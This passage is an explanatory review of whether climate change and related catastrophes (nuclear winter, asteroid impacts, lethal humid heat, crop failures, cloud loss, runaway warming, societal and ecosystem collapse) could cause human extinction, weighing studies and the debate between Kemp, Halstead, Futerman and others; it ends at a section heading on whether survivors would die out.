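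*Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examined how New Zealand could feed itself in a nuclear winter if all its trade stopped. Several combinations of frost-resistant crops, such as wheat and carrots, could feed the whole population. At current production, however, these crops would fall 71% short of what people needed in the most severe nuclear winter. The country normally produces far more milk and meat than its people eat, so the real shortfall would be smaller. The study left out food awaiting export because it would soon run out. Fuel may be a harder problem, as New Zealand's only oil refinery closed in 2022.

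In *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact*, Salotti (2022) examines how large an impact it would take to kill everyone, including people on islands and in bunkers, using an asteroid 100 km across as a reference. At 30 km per second, it would release about 4.7 × 10²⁶ joules, enough to boil the top 200 metres of the ocean. Hot rock vapour would surround the planet, and the surface would heat up by hundreds of degrees before a dark winter that lasted for centuries.

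Salotti did not calculate the smallest impact that would cause human extinction. He writes that an asteroid 10 km across could threaten large populations but would leave safe places, while Ord thinks an impact of that size would threaten human extinction. An object 100 km across has about a thousand times the volume of one 10 km across, so the smallest fatal size could fall within a very wide range.

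Even the largest impact might leave survivors. In *Long term shelters to avoid humanity extinction*, Salotti (2023) writes that people might live underground for decades. In an earlier paper, he explains that they would probably die out eventually because they would have no solar power, could not easily go outside to mend a pipe, and would have to make every spare part themselves.

Salotti puts the chance that a giant comet will hit the Earth in the next 100 years at about 2 in a trillion, though he says this could be off by a factor of 10 or 100. People would usually have centuries of warning before a giant asteroid hit, but less than six years before a comet did.

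These models support the claim about human adaptability as far as the species is concerned, but not for most of the people alive today.

### The wet-bulb limit

Food stocks and shelters are less useful against heat, because warming from carbon dioxide would long outlast them. *The existential risk space of climate change* notes that writers on existential risk often see excess heat as the most direct limit to human survival. A resting adult produces about 100 watts of heat, which must pass to the surroundings. The limit depends on humidity as well as temperature, because in hot weather the body loses heat mainly by sweating, and sweat evaporates slowly in humid air.

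Wet-bulb temperature combines heat and humidity. It is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth with air blowing over it, which is roughly the lowest temperature that evaporation can produce. It equals the ordinary air temperature at 100% relative humidity and is much lower in dry air.

In *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, Sherwood and Huber (2010) used wet-bulb temperature to derive a physical limit on human heat tolerance. The body's core is at about 37 °C, and the skin must stay at or below 35 °C for heat to flow outwards. If the wet-bulb temperature is above 35 °C, even wet skin in a strong wind cannot lose heat, so the core keeps warming. People could endure this for only a few hours.

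Sherwood and Huber then asked how much global warming would bring such conditions. In weather data for 1999 to 2008, the wet-bulb temperature never passed 31 °C, and the most common yearly peak was 26–27 °C. In their climate model, the peaks rose by only 0.75 °C for each degree of global warming, because the tropics warm more slowly than the rest of the world. About 7 °C of global warming would raise the peaks by 5 °C, and the hottest places would pass 35 °C. Warming of 11–12 °C would raise the peaks by 8.5 °C, which would bring the most common yearly peak to 35 °C and affect places where most people now live.

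The 35 °C wet-bulb limit on human heat tolerance mainly concerns the loss of habitable land. Sherwood and Huber say that 10 °C of warming would likely nearly halve the habitable area. In a simulation of roughly that much warming, even Siberia had humid heat beyond anything in today's tropics, but large areas stayed below the limit. For humans to go extinct, heat would also have to kill the people in those areas or stop them from growing food.

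Mammals lived through past climates almost this hot. Sherwood and Huber estimate that the highest wet-bulb temperatures reached about 36 °C in the warm period that included the early Eocene, but that the usual yearly peak was 32–33 °C, which would have left most places habitable. In simulations of the end of the Cretaceous, *The body temperature of Tyrannosaurus rex* found that the wet-bulb temperature never passed 35 °C. The survival of those animals is therefore consistent with a physical limit on the heat mammals can tolerate.

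Later work suggests that wet-bulb temperatures of 35 °C will arrive sooner than Sherwood and Huber expected. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* (Powis, Byrne and colleagues, 2023) reviews more detailed models in which they occasionally occur around the Persian Gulf and in South Asia at 3–4 °C of warming. Twenty-one weather stations have already recorded them. These extremes are brief or local, whereas Sherwood and Huber looked for heat that came every year and lasted for hours over a wide area.

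### Lower limits in living people

The 35 °C wet-bulb limit assumes a person who is naked, soaked, motionless and in the shade, in gale-force wind. In practice, people reach their limits at lower wet-bulb temperatures. *Greatly enhanced risk to humans* (Vecellio, Kong and colleagues, 2023) uses measurements of young, healthy adults who were barely exerting themselves. In humid air, their core temperatures began to climb without levelling off at a wet-bulb temperature of about 30.6 °C. In hotter, drier air, this happened at even lower wet-bulb temperatures.

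Uncompensable heat stress begins when the body starts to overheat, though death may still be many hours away. In *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation*, Meade, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) measured the limit at which this happened in each of 12 volunteers. The limits averaged about 32.3 °C. They then exposed the volunteers to conditions above and below their limits for up to nine hours. At about 33.7 °C, core temperatures were on course to reach heatstroke levels within 10 hours. At 30.9 °C, core temperatures also kept rising, but so slowly that heatstroke would have taken more than a day.

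A cool night could therefore save someone who had spent the day slightly above the limit. But humid heatwaves often give little relief at night. Sherwood and Huber found that the wet-bulb temperature usually falls by only 2–3 °C overnight.

Using the lower limit, Vecellio and colleagues calculate that at 3 °C of warming, exposure to uncompensable heat would total about 350 billion person-hours a year, over 400 times as many as with the 35 °C limit. At 4 °C, 2.7 billion people would face the equivalent of at least a week of eight-hour days in such heat each year, and 364 million would face three months. Al Hudaydah in Yemen would have about 2,400 hours a year, or 300 eight-hour days. Below 2 °C, there would be little widespread exposure.

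Australian National University's *Deadly heat stress conditions already occurring* (2026) describes a study of six heatwaves between 2003 and 2024, in cities including Mecca, Phoenix and Seville. The study used a model of the body that accounts for age and sunlight. All six heatwaves exceeded the model's survival limit for older people in full sun, although the highest wet-bulb temperature was only 30.85 °C. Mother Jones' *Nonsurvivable* (2026) reports that Phoenix and Larkana, Pakistan, had periods when shade would not have saved people over 65. In Larkana, young adults in full sun would also have died.

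The great majority of people in these cities survived, although five of the six heatwaves were each associated with at least 1,000 deaths and the real toll may have been higher. A limit for one exposed person cannot be used as a forecast for a population, because the model assumes six hours of exposure and most people can find shade, water, a fan or a cooler room. *Simplicity lacks robustness when projecting heat-health outcomes in a changing climate* argues that a single limit such as 35 °C can understate the danger to people who are old, ill or at work, and overstate it for people with good technology.

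Air conditioning would not protect everyone. Sherwood and Huber doubt that billions of poor people could afford it, and they warn that a power cut would become life-threatening. Air conditioning would also not protect crops or most livestock. Outdoor workers have less choice about exposure. Harvard's *Deadly heat coming for healthy people* describes projections by Yuanchao Fan and Kaighin McColl that account for sunlight. At 4 °C of warming, 127 million farmers would face uncompensable heat on about 14 days a year and would have to work at night or early in the morning.

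The 2.7 °C of warming that current policies imply could therefore cause many more heat deaths and make parts of South Asia and the Gulf very hard to live in without cooling. None of these studies suggests that heat could kill people everywhere.

### The human climate niche

Another approach is to look at where people have chosen to live. In 2020, the ecologist Chi Xu and his colleagues compared maps of population and climate for the past 6,000 years. They found that people had consistently concentrated in places with average annual temperatures of around 11–15 °C, a range they called the human climate niche. Depending on emissions and population growth, they projected that 1 to 3 billion people would live outside the niche by 2070 if nobody moved. In a 2023 follow-up, Timothy Lenton and his colleagues estimated that about a third of humanity would be outside it at 2.7 °C of warming.

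Critics mainly object that places outside the niche can still be habitable. The geographer Mike Hulme has long criticised studies that predict the future of societies from climate alone, as though technology and politics would stay the same. The concentration of people around 13 °C may owe as much to fertile soils, rivers and the early growth of farming in China and Europe as to temperature. Lenton's team found a second peak in population density at about 27 °C, mostly in monsoon Asia. Singapore, one of the richest places in the world, is about that hot.

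Xu's team can answer that the pattern lasted through 6,000 years of technological change, which would be surprising if temperature hardly mattered. However, the population maps for early periods are reconstructions. The niche is best read as measuring how many people would face a climate with little precedent for dense settlement. It does not estimate deaths or how much land would become uninhabitable.

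### Crop yields and simultaneous harvest failures

Warming will probably harm the food supply well before it makes large areas too hot for people. In the most comprehensive recent study of yields, published in 2025, Andrew Hultgren and his colleagues used records of six staple crops from more than 12,000 regions to measure how yields respond to weather and how farmers adapt as their climate and incomes change. They estimated that each degree of warming reduces world production by about 120 kilocalories per person per day, or 4.4% of recommended consumption.

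At that rate, 2.7 °C of warming would mean about 160 fewer kilocalories per person per day than today's 1.4 °C. With very high emissions, yields in 2100 would be 24% lower than without further warming, even after farmers adapted. If emissions fell quickly to net zero, the loss would be 11%. In the high-emissions case, adaptation and rising incomes would offset about a third of the damage by the end of the century.

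These losses are relative to what farmers would otherwise have grown, so actual harvests could still rise if better seeds and methods outpaced the damage. Results from models that simulate plant growth are more mixed. In 2021 Jonas Jägermeyr and his colleagues combined several of these models and found that very high emissions would cut maize yields by 24% late in the century but raise wheat yields by 18%, partly because wheat grows faster with more carbon dioxide. Both approaches project far smaller losses than the 90% in Xia's darkest case, and the losses would occur over decades. Extinction through crop failure is therefore very unlikely, though hunger could still kill many people in countries that cannot afford imports.

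Average yields also don't show the risk of several countries having bad harvests in the same year. In 2018, Michelle Tigchelaar and her colleagues studied the four largest maize exporters, which supply 87% of the maize on world markets. They calculated that the chance of all four losing more than 10% of their crop in the same year, which is close to zero in today's climate, would rise to 7% at 2 °C of warming and 86% at 4 °C. They assumed that farmers would keep growing the same varieties in the same places, so the 86% figure is probably too high.

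Models may underestimate how often harvests fail in different places at the same time. The jet stream, a band of fast wind high in the atmosphere, sometimes settles into large waves that bring heat or drought to several farming regions at once. Kai Kornhuber and his colleagues found in 2023 that models reproduce the waves but underestimate the damage to harvests.

Xia's team reports that world production has not fallen by as much as 7% in any year since FAO's records began in 1961. Grain stocks could cover a shortfall that large at least once. People would go hungry mainly because prices rose and governments restricted food exports, so the number of deaths would depend on how governments responded.

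### Loss of low clouds

All of these estimates assume that warming rises fairly steadily with carbon dioxide. In 2019 Tapio Schneider and his colleagues described how it might jump. Low sheets of cloud called stratocumulus cover about a fifth of the ocean at low latitudes and cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. They last because their tops radiate heat upwards, which cools the air there. That air sinks, and the churning draws up moisture from the sea. Carbon dioxide and water vapour above the cloud block some of the radiation, which weakens the cooling and churning.

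In the simulation, the clouds broke up when carbon dioxide rose above about 1,200 parts per million (ppm). Their loss warmed the world by about 8 °C, in addition to the warming from the carbon dioxide itself. The clouds returned only after carbon dioxide had fallen far below 1,200 ppm.

A concentration of 1,200 ppm is slightly more than two doublings of the pre-industrial 280 ppm. If each doubling brings 3 °C, the carbon dioxide would cause about 6 °C of warming and the clouds would raise the total to about 14 °C. That is above the 11–12 °C at which Sherwood and Huber expected lethal heat to reach where most people live. An enormous amount of habitable land would be lost, and people would probably die on a vast scale. Human extinction would still be doubtful, because mammals flourished near the poles in the early Eocene, which was about as hot.

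The carbon dioxide concentration at which the clouds would break up is uncertain. Schneider's team simulated a patch of cloud only a few kilometres wide and represented the rest of the atmosphere very simply. When they let the sinking air above the clouds weaken, as many climate models predict, the clouds broke up at a higher concentration. The early Eocene offers some indirect support for the idea that cloud break-up adds warming, since its heat is hard to reproduce in many climate models without some extra source of warming.

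Burning fossil fuels could raise carbon dioxide to 1,200 ppm, but only with a huge expansion in their use. Sherwood and Huber cite an estimate that burning all available fuel would produce 2.75 doublings of the concentration by 2300, bringing it to almost 1,900 ppm. The present concentration is about 430 ppm, and at the current rate of increase it would take more than 250 years to reach 1,200 ppm. On a path with about 2.7 °C of warming, it would reach roughly 600 ppm in 2100.

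### Runaway warming

A runaway greenhouse is a far more extreme possibility, and it would certainly cause extinction. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. A very moist atmosphere can radiate only a limited amount of heat to space, about 282 watts per square metre according to a 2013 calculation by Colin Goldblatt and colleagues. If the planet absorbed more sunlight than that, it would keep warming until the oceans boiled away. The Earth now absorbs about 240 watts per square metre.

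Goldblatt's team concluded that greenhouse gases could in theory trigger a runaway greenhouse effect, but that human emissions are probably too small to do so. Ramses Ramirez and his colleagues tested this in 2014 with a similar model. Under their most pessimistic assumptions, the climate came close to a runaway at 12 times the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide, or about 3,400 ppm. Under more realistic assumptions, it stayed stable. They estimated that fossil fuels could raise carbon dioxide to at most 10 times the pre-industrial level.

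The moist greenhouse that Turchin and his coauthors fear is less extreme: the oceans remain, but the planet is far too hot for people. Max Popp and his colleagues produced one in a 2016 simulation with only 1,520 ppm of carbon dioxide, a level that fossil fuels could exceed. But their simulated planet was covered entirely by water and had no ocean currents, so the figure cannot be applied directly to the Earth.

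Past climates are evidence against such a low threshold. Carbon dioxide reached about 3,000 ppm at the end of the Permian without causing a moist greenhouse, but the Sun was about 2% dimmer then, so that concentration is equivalent to only about 1,200 ppm today. The PETM did not cause a moist greenhouse either, and it is a better test because the Sun was only about 0.5% dimmer than today.

Fossil fuels are therefore very unlikely to cause either state. In 2012, Goldblatt and Andrew Watson reached much the same conclusion about a full runaway, but they added that scientists understand hot, steamy atmospheres poorly. They could not completely rule out a jump to a much warmer climate short of a runaway.

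## How climate damage could lead to the collapse of societies

Projected heat and crop losses would leave the world with habitable land and enough food overall. But a society can collapse under a stress that nearly all its members could survive, because it also needs them to cooperate. A bank with sound loans can fail in a day if its depositors expect it to. Similarly, a government can lose control of a country that still has enough food if merchants hoard grain in the hope of higher prices and soldiers doubt that they will be paid.

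The Bengal famine of 1943 killed about 2 to 3 million people. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1981 that the food supply at the time was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years. Wartime inflation had made rice too expensive for farm labourers and fishermen. Some historians think the shortage was larger, but few doubt that prices and government decisions strongly influenced who starved.

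The state of a society before a shock matters too. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (Kemp, 2023) describes two similar droughts at the Maya city of Caracol. The city came through one with few signs of trouble, but the other coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis when Caracol was already suffering from war and inequality.

### From failed harvests to state failure

In a risk cascade, one harm sets off others. The best-documented example starts with crop losses. Heat and drought cut Russia's grain harvest by about a third in the summer of 2010, and warming makes it more likely that several big exporters will have similar losses in the same year.

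That August the Russian government banned grain exports. A ban keeps food cheaper at home but takes grain off the world market, which gives other governments a reason to do the same. Will Martin and Kym Anderson estimated that in an earlier crisis, between 2006 and 2008, governments' efforts to shield their own markets caused 45% of the rise in the world price of rice and almost 30% of the rise in the price of wheat. Rice harvests were good at the time, so policy can cause a price crisis even when the weather does little damage to crops.

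World wheat prices roughly doubled between June 2010 and February 2011. A rise like this does the most harm in poor countries that import their grain, where households spend much of their income on food.

There is also fairly good evidence that high food prices cause unrest. The economist Marc Bellemare compared monthly food prices from 1990 to 2011 with the number of news reports of food riots, an imperfect measure of unrest. Because unrest can also raise prices, he used natural disasters to pick out price rises that had another cause. He found that higher prices led to more unrest, but price volatility did not.

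The step from unrest to state failure is much less certain. Food prices set off protests in dozens of countries in 2007 and 2008, and Haiti's senate dismissed the prime minister, but no state collapsed as a result. Bread prices were one of many grievances in Egypt in 2011, when the president was forced out but the army and civil service stayed in place. The Sri Lankan state also survived in 2022, when protesters drove the president from office after a debt crisis and a failed harvest.

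Researchers have studied the link between climate and civil war intensively but disagree about its strength. In 2015 Colin Kelley and his colleagues argued that a drought made more likely by warming had driven many Syrian farmers into the cities before the war began in 2011. Jan Selby and his colleagues replied in 2017 that the migration was much smaller than claimed and that economic policy explained much of it. In 2019 Katharine Mach and her colleagues surveyed 11 experts who had disagreed in print. The experts estimated that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. They considered poverty, weak states, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence more important. On average, they gave a 26% chance that 4 °C of warming would substantially increase the risk.

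Nobody has measured how often such a crisis leads to war between major powers or spreads from one failed state to the rest of the world. A worldwide collapse depends on these last steps, which are conjecture.

In *Re-framing the threat of global warming*, Richards, Lupton and Allwood (2021) assembled evidence on how climate change could lead to collapse through food insecurity. Because modern collapses are rare, they used deaths, conflict and emigration as signs of collapse, although deaths and emigration can also rise greatly in a country that does not collapse. They combined the links from 41 studies into a diagram of causes and effects. Richards's thesis, *Reframing global warming for better risk management*, reports thousands of feedback loops in such a diagram, meaning paths of arrows that lead back to where they began. This large number does not by itself show that the risk is high,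 because the number of possible loops rises steeply as arrows are added, and an arrow shows that one thing affects another but not by how much.

### The case for taking collapse seriously

Kemp and colleagues think that researchers have neglected these chains because single hazards are easier to study. They cite a review of 2,143 papers on health and climate, only 9% of which discussed extreme effects or wider crises such as famine and conflict. Hazards can also combine, as when a cyclone destroys the power grid and leaves people without cooling in the heatwave that follows. Kemp and colleagues think a collapse would more likely begin in one region and spread than strike every country at once. They suggest adapting models of the 2007–2008 financial crisis to find where shortages or export bans would do the most damage.

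In 2021 Beard, Kemp and five colleagues accepted that nobody had yet described a clear and credible way for climate change to cause a global catastrophe. They thought the warming would probably not be too great or too fast for people to adapt to. But it might demand more coordination than governments can manage, or set off reactions that undo attempts to adapt.

Beard and coauthors offered one example, which they called a global systems death spiral. The loss of pollinators and fertile soil reduces harvests, food shortages destabilise governments, and weak governments stop protecting land and wildlife, so the losses continue. There is some evidence for each step, including the last, since conflict and poor governance are among the main causes of wildlife loss. But the loop keeps growing only if each turn does at least as much damage as the one before, and they did not estimate whether it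 would.

They also cited a study that found 60 past incidents, nearly one a year, that might have led to nuclear war. In their view, peace has depended more on governments' ability to defuse dangerous moments than on a lack of such moments, and climate change could weaken that ability. The argument is plausible, but they acknowledge that no one has rigorously tested it.

Constantin Arnscheidt and his colleagues (2025) generalised this approach. They treat the world's economies, governments and cultures as one global system, through which almost any hazard affects people. They distinguish a complicated system, such as a jet engine, from a complex one. An engineer can work out what a jet engine will do from its parts, but the behaviour of a complex system emerges from how its parts interact and adapt. They draw on earlier work that describes three ways crises build up: stress can accumulate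 slowly until something gives way, several stresses can strike at once, or one failure can spread through a network.

The framework corrects the mistake of treating the risk from a hazard as a property of the hazard alone. It does not provide an estimate of how likely a collapse is. The same connections that spread a shortage also bring in food after a bad harvest, and only measurement can show which effect is larger. The three works share authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be.

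### The reply that the risks are overstated

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied within months in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022). They agree that catastrophes deserve study but deny that researchers have neglected them. About half of the scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on climate impacts refer to the highest-emissions scenarios, which are now widely considered implausible. Kemp and colleagues based their maps of extreme heat partly on a scenario in which the world has no climate policy and still relies heavily on coal in 2100.

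Burgess and colleagues give 2.1 to 3.5 °C of warming by 2100 as a more plausible high case, almost the same as Climate Action Tracker's current range. They cite projections that this would make the world economy about 2% to 15% smaller than it would otherwise be. Even on pessimistic assumptions about growth, income per person would more than double in most countries. If incomes doubled and warming then cut them by 15%, people would still be 70% richer than today.

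They add that fear of catastrophe has also done harm. Predictions of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation and to China's one-child policy. Sri Lanka's harvest failed after the government, concerned about pollution, suddenly banned synthetic fertiliser and pesticides.

Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, concede that the highest emissions look unlikely, but point out that the planet could still reach the same temperatures if it responds more strongly than expected or if emissions continue for longer. They also object that counting scenarios is a poor way to measure attention to catastrophe, since a paper can use a high-emissions scenario without examining whether a society would fail. Searching for temperatures rather than scenario names gives a different result. Kemp's chapter reports that under 10% of the temperatures mentioned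 in IPCC reports are 3 °C or more. Halstead replies that the choice of search term determines the outcome. Both counts can be right, because the literature contains many studies of high emissions and few of social breakdown.

The main point of the reply is that high warming and catastrophe are different things. Kemp and colleagues list five layers in which something could go badly wrong: emissions, the planet's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies, and how people react. If each layer had a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the layers were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

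1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%

This calculation largely assumes its conclusion. Nobody measured the 1%, and the formula applies only if a bad outcome in any single layer is enough to cause a catastrophe. If all five had to go wrong, the chance would be 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion. The true chance is somewhere between these figures, since high emissions harm nobody unless they lead to impacts, while a fragile society might collapse under fairly mild impacts. The layers also affect one another, as Kemp and colleagues say, which makes both figures unreliable. The calculation does show that moderate warming is not enough to rule out a catastrophe.

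Halstead cites studies that add up the effects of warming on farming, sea level, health and work, which typically find losses of 1% to 5% of world output. One of the most thorough, from 2019, finds a loss of about 5% by 2100 even with very high emissions. He also examines how climate change could lead to war between states through civil conflict and political instability. He concludes that it is at most a minor influence on relations between powers such as the United States and China, whose rivalry has other causes.

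Other economists find far greater damage. In 2024 Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated that each degree of global warming eventually lowers world output by about 12%. More importantly, most of these models leave out war, state failure and panic, so a small predicted loss is no evidence that warming will not cause a war. It does suggest that the ordinary economic strain on most governments will be modest, and that strain is what would have to make them collapse.

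### A mechanism that kills or a system that fails

Halstead and Gideon Futerman, who studies solar geoengineering and existential risk, debated in 2022 what should count as evidence. Halstead looks for a mechanism by which climate change would either kill people on a vast scale directly or clearly raise the chance of something else that would. He asked Futerman to set out one chain of events that would end in catastrophe.

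Futerman thinks this demand excludes the most worrying cases, because a closely connected world can fail in ways no one can map beforehand. He illustrates risk with a peanut allergy. The peanut is the hazard, the allergy is the vulnerability, and being in the same room as the peanut is the exposure. A researcher who studies only peanuts will conclude that they are harmless to most people and miss why one person died. Futerman would therefore look for weak points in the system and thresholds to avoid, even without knowing what might cause the world to cross them.

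Halstead objects that the same argument would apply to badly priced water, antibiotic resistance and restrictive housing rules, which also do economic damage comparable to that of climate change. If damage on that scale could bring down civilisation, each of these could too, and the world would probably not have survived this long. In 1980 the world was poorer and less able to cope, yet droughts and floods did not set off a global cascade. Deaths from weather disasters have fallen greatly over the past century.

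Futerman replies that the world has also become more connected, and that a highly globalised economy is only a few decades old. Such a short record can't rule out a rare global cascade. If the chance of one were 5% per century, there would be a 98% chance of seeing none in 40 years. The record counts against the idea that ordinary bad weather can topple the world economy, but it is only weak evidence against the idea that rarer and larger shocks could.

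Futerman and Halstead both consider a climate catastrophe unlikely and disagree mainly about the burden of proof. Futerman thinks the claim that a catastrophe will not happen needs stronger evidence than the claim that it could, whereas Halstead wants the best estimate of the probability in either case. Futerman's rule makes sense for deciding what to investigate, but it is less useful for deciding which dangers to prioritize, because almost any large stress on a complex system could contribute to its failure.

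Toby Ord, who joined the discussion, prefers to start with simple models and add complexity only where it corrects an obvious fault. He said he was waiting for the complex approach to produce important results. Another participant gave the example of New Zealand, which has no oil refinery. This matters because the country moves its food by road. A list of hazards would probably omit this weakness, which a government could act on.

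Futerman's research shows that interacting dangers do not always make each other worse. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. If a disaster stopped it, the warming it had masked would return within years. Many researchers fear this sudden warming, but Futerman's early work suggests that if the disaster were a nuclear war, the warming might make the nuclear winter slightly milder.

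### Tipping points already close

Gradual warming could also cause sudden changes that strain societies more than the economic models account for. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change in part of the climate or a living system sustains itself. Kemp cites an assessment of 16 parts of the Earth system that could pass such a threshold. It found that six would probably do so at 1.5–2 °C of warming.

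Global Tipping Points, a research project based at the University of Exeter, reported in 2025 that warm-water coral reefs are already crossing their tipping threshold. The National Oceanography Centre (2025) estimates that threshold at about 1.2 °C of warming, with a range of 1 to 1.5 °C, and gives a more than 99% chance that reefs will tip even if warming stops at 1.5 °C. Parts of the polar ice sheets may also have passed their thresholds, which would eventually raise sea levels by several metres.

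The loss of coral reefs and ice sheets would harm hundreds of millions of people, but neither is an obvious cause of worldwide collapse. Reefs support livelihoods on particular coasts, and ice sheets take centuries or longer to melt, which gives cities time to build defences or move. A shutdown of the Atlantic circulation, the currents that carry warm water north, would be a greater threat to food. An analysis by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development estimates that a shutdown on top of 2.5 °C of warming would eliminate about half the world's land suitable for wheat and maize. Estimates of how much warming would trigger a shutdown vary widely. Halstead acknowledges that economic models handle tipping points badly, but he doubts that including them would turn modest losses into a collapse. His view seems reasonable for reefs but much harder to justify for the Atlantic circulation.

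### Ecosystem collapse and the species people need

The death of the reefs raises the separate possibility that people will destroy so much of the living world that it can no longer support them. EcoResilience Initiative's *Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk* estimates that 5,000 to 100,000 species, at most about 1% of living species, would be enough for bare human survival. The group campaigns to protect biodiversity, so it has no obvious motive to play down the danger.

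The author listed the services that ecosystems provide, such as pollination and clean water, and judged that each needs between 1 and 20 species. The author then added up the species and multiplied the sum by the number of biomes, or types of habitat, in the world. With 85 broadly defined biomes, the total is 7,480 species, or 88 per biome. With 500 narrower ones, it is 81,500 species, or 163 per biome.

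The author admits that the total is too low in some respects and too high in others. The list omits some services, along with the species that support the ones it includes. But it also overcounts, because salt lakes and mud plains would never provide every service, and one species can do several jobs or live in several biomes. The author considers the total very low for keeping the world's ecosystems productive, but more than a handful of people would need.

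The article also claims that civilisation is safe, but the estimate cannot show this, because a handful of survivors is not a civilisation. Needing only 1% of species also does not mean that people could safely lose 99% of them, because the remaining species might not be the ones people need. The table gives the chance of losing every species able to provide a service if extinctions happened at random.

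| Species able to provide the service | Half of all species lost | 90% lost | 99% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 5 | 3% | 59% | 95% |
| 20 | About 1 in a million | 12% | 82% |

Spare species would therefore protect people well if half of all species were lost, but poorly if nearly all were. Extinctions are not random, and people would try to save the crops, bees and microbes they rely on. Nobody forecasts losses near 90% this century, so the estimate makes human extinction through species loss alone look very unlikely.

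EcoResilience Initiative also argues that ecosystem collapses rarely spread. It found only six documented cases of collapse with knock-on effects, such as a die-off of starfish that let sea urchins strip kelp forests bare. Neighbouring ecosystems did not collapse in any of the six. Land destroyed by volcanoes or herbicides usually recovered within 40 to 80 years. By one measure, the Netherlands has kept only about 15% of its original biodiversity, yet it is among the richest countries in Europe.

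These examples are less reassuring for the world as a whole. A burnt hillside recovers because seeds and animals arrive from undamaged land nearby. The Netherlands imports timber, animal feed and much else from ecosystems abroad, but countries could not all do this at once. Kemp, by contrast, concludes from recent research that larger and more complex ecosystems can collapse more quickly and completely. That research found that large ecosystems collapse faster relative to their size, though they still take longer than small ones.

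Kareiva and Carranza (2018), in *Existential risk due to ecosystem collapse*, largely agree with EcoResilience Initiative about species but not about the environment. They reviewed nine proposed planetary boundaries, which are limits on human pressures such as pollution and land clearing. They found no way that losing even half of all species could end civilisation, partly because the number of species in any one place often holds steady as arriving species replace those that vanish. They also dismissed five other boundaries as existential risks, including those for nitrogen and chemical pollution.

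They did not dismiss climate change, fresh water and ocean acidification. These three affect food and water directly, interact with each other, and have delayed effects. London's smog of 1952 killed 12,000 people and quickly led to controls on pollution. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, does most of its harm decades after its release, so people see the harm too late to prevent it. Warming can also release more carbon.

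Kareiva and Carranza are most worried about stresses that combine. In India in 2012, a heatwave increased the demand for air conditioning and irrigation, the grid failed, and more than 600 million people lost the cooling that was meant to protect them. This shows how adaptation can create a new weakness. But India did not collapse, and none of their other examples of combined stresses, such as heavier rain on ageing dams, threatened a whole civilisation. They also call the end of civilisation in a single region "existential", though this is much less severe than extinction or permanent collapse.

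Kemp goes further and describes how the last human might die. In this scenario, the world is 4 °C warmer in 2075 and relies on solar geoengineering. Nuclear war stops the geoengineering, and the survivors of the nuclear winter face sudden heat, depleted fisheries and an escaped smallpox virus. Kemp calls this speculative and says that no one knows whether ecological breakdown could cause extinction. Any scenario with so many steps is very improbable, although a great many others could also end in extinction. The scenario better supports Kemp's more modest claim that climate change would probably be one cause among several, because most of the deaths in it come from nuclear war and disease.

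An ecosystem can also stop providing what people need without losing a single species. India's vultures almost disappeared in the 1990s after farmers began giving cattle a painkiller that poisons the birds. Carcasses that the vultures would have eaten rotted, and feral dogs and rats multiplied. The economists Eyal Frank and Anant Sudarshan estimate that the vultures' decline caused about 500,000 human deaths between 2000 and 2005. Even this many deaths did not threaten the Indian state.

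### Whether economies fail like food webs

The palaeontologist Douglas Erwin has compared mass extinctions to power-grid failures. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees, and the failure spread until some 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. Erwin suggests that ecosystems can also absorb losses for a long time and then fail suddenly. He used the comparison to argue that a sixth mass extinction has not begun, because once such a cascade had begun it would be too late to stop it.

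Theory gives the idea some support. In 1972 the ecologist Robert May showed that a large random network of species tends to return to balance after a small disturbance only if:

σ√(SC) < 1

Here S is the number of species, C is the share of possible pairs that interact, and σ is the typical strength of an interaction compared with each species' own tendency to return to normal. With 100 species and 10% of the pairs interacting, σ must stay below about 0.32 for the network to be stable. If 40% interact, the limit falls to 0.16. More connections can therefore make a network less stable. Real food webs are not random, and their structure may make them more stable than May's formula predicts. In 2006 Peter Roopnarine simulated a food web from before the end-Permian extinction and found that damage to plants caused few further extinctions until it passed a threshold, after which it caused a great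 many.

Financial networks can behave similarly. Daron Acemoglu and his colleagues showed in 2015 that dense links between banks absorb small losses by sharing them out, but spread large ones. This fits the warning from Kemp and colleagues about networks where a few dominant members connect to everyone else. Food trade has some of the same structure, since a few countries supply most of the maize on world markets, and India alone sells about 40% of traded rice. When India banned exports of ordinary white rice in 2023, world rice prices reached their highest level in about 15 years.

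The comparison is weaker for recovery after a failure. Extinct species never return, but engineers restored most of the power within two days of the 2003 blackout because the plants and lines were intact. Economies can also find substitutes far faster than animals can evolve a new diet. Russia supplied over half of Germany's imported gas in 2021, but its pipeline deliveries had stopped by September 2022. Many economists had feared a deep recession, but German output grew slightly in 2022 as firms saved energy and the country bought gas elsewhere.

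Europe outbid poorer countries for some of that gas, and Pakistan and Bangladesh had blackouts. A rich country can replace lost supplies as long as someone else has more to sell, so the main danger is a shock that hits most suppliers at once.

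## Recovery after collapse and estimates of existential risk

A worldwide collapse would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors died out or their descendants never recovered. Even 1,000 years of poverty, or some 40 generations, would not qualify if a full recovery followed. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked the researcher Luisa Rodriguez whether a global catastrophe would be a temporary setback or would permanently limit what humanity can accomplish.

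Haydn Belfield's chapter "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk", in the collection *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), explores what might lead from a collapse to extinction or to recovery. Avoiding extinction and recovering are separate problems, because people who could feed themselves might still be unable to rebuild an industrial economy.

### Whether the survivors would die out

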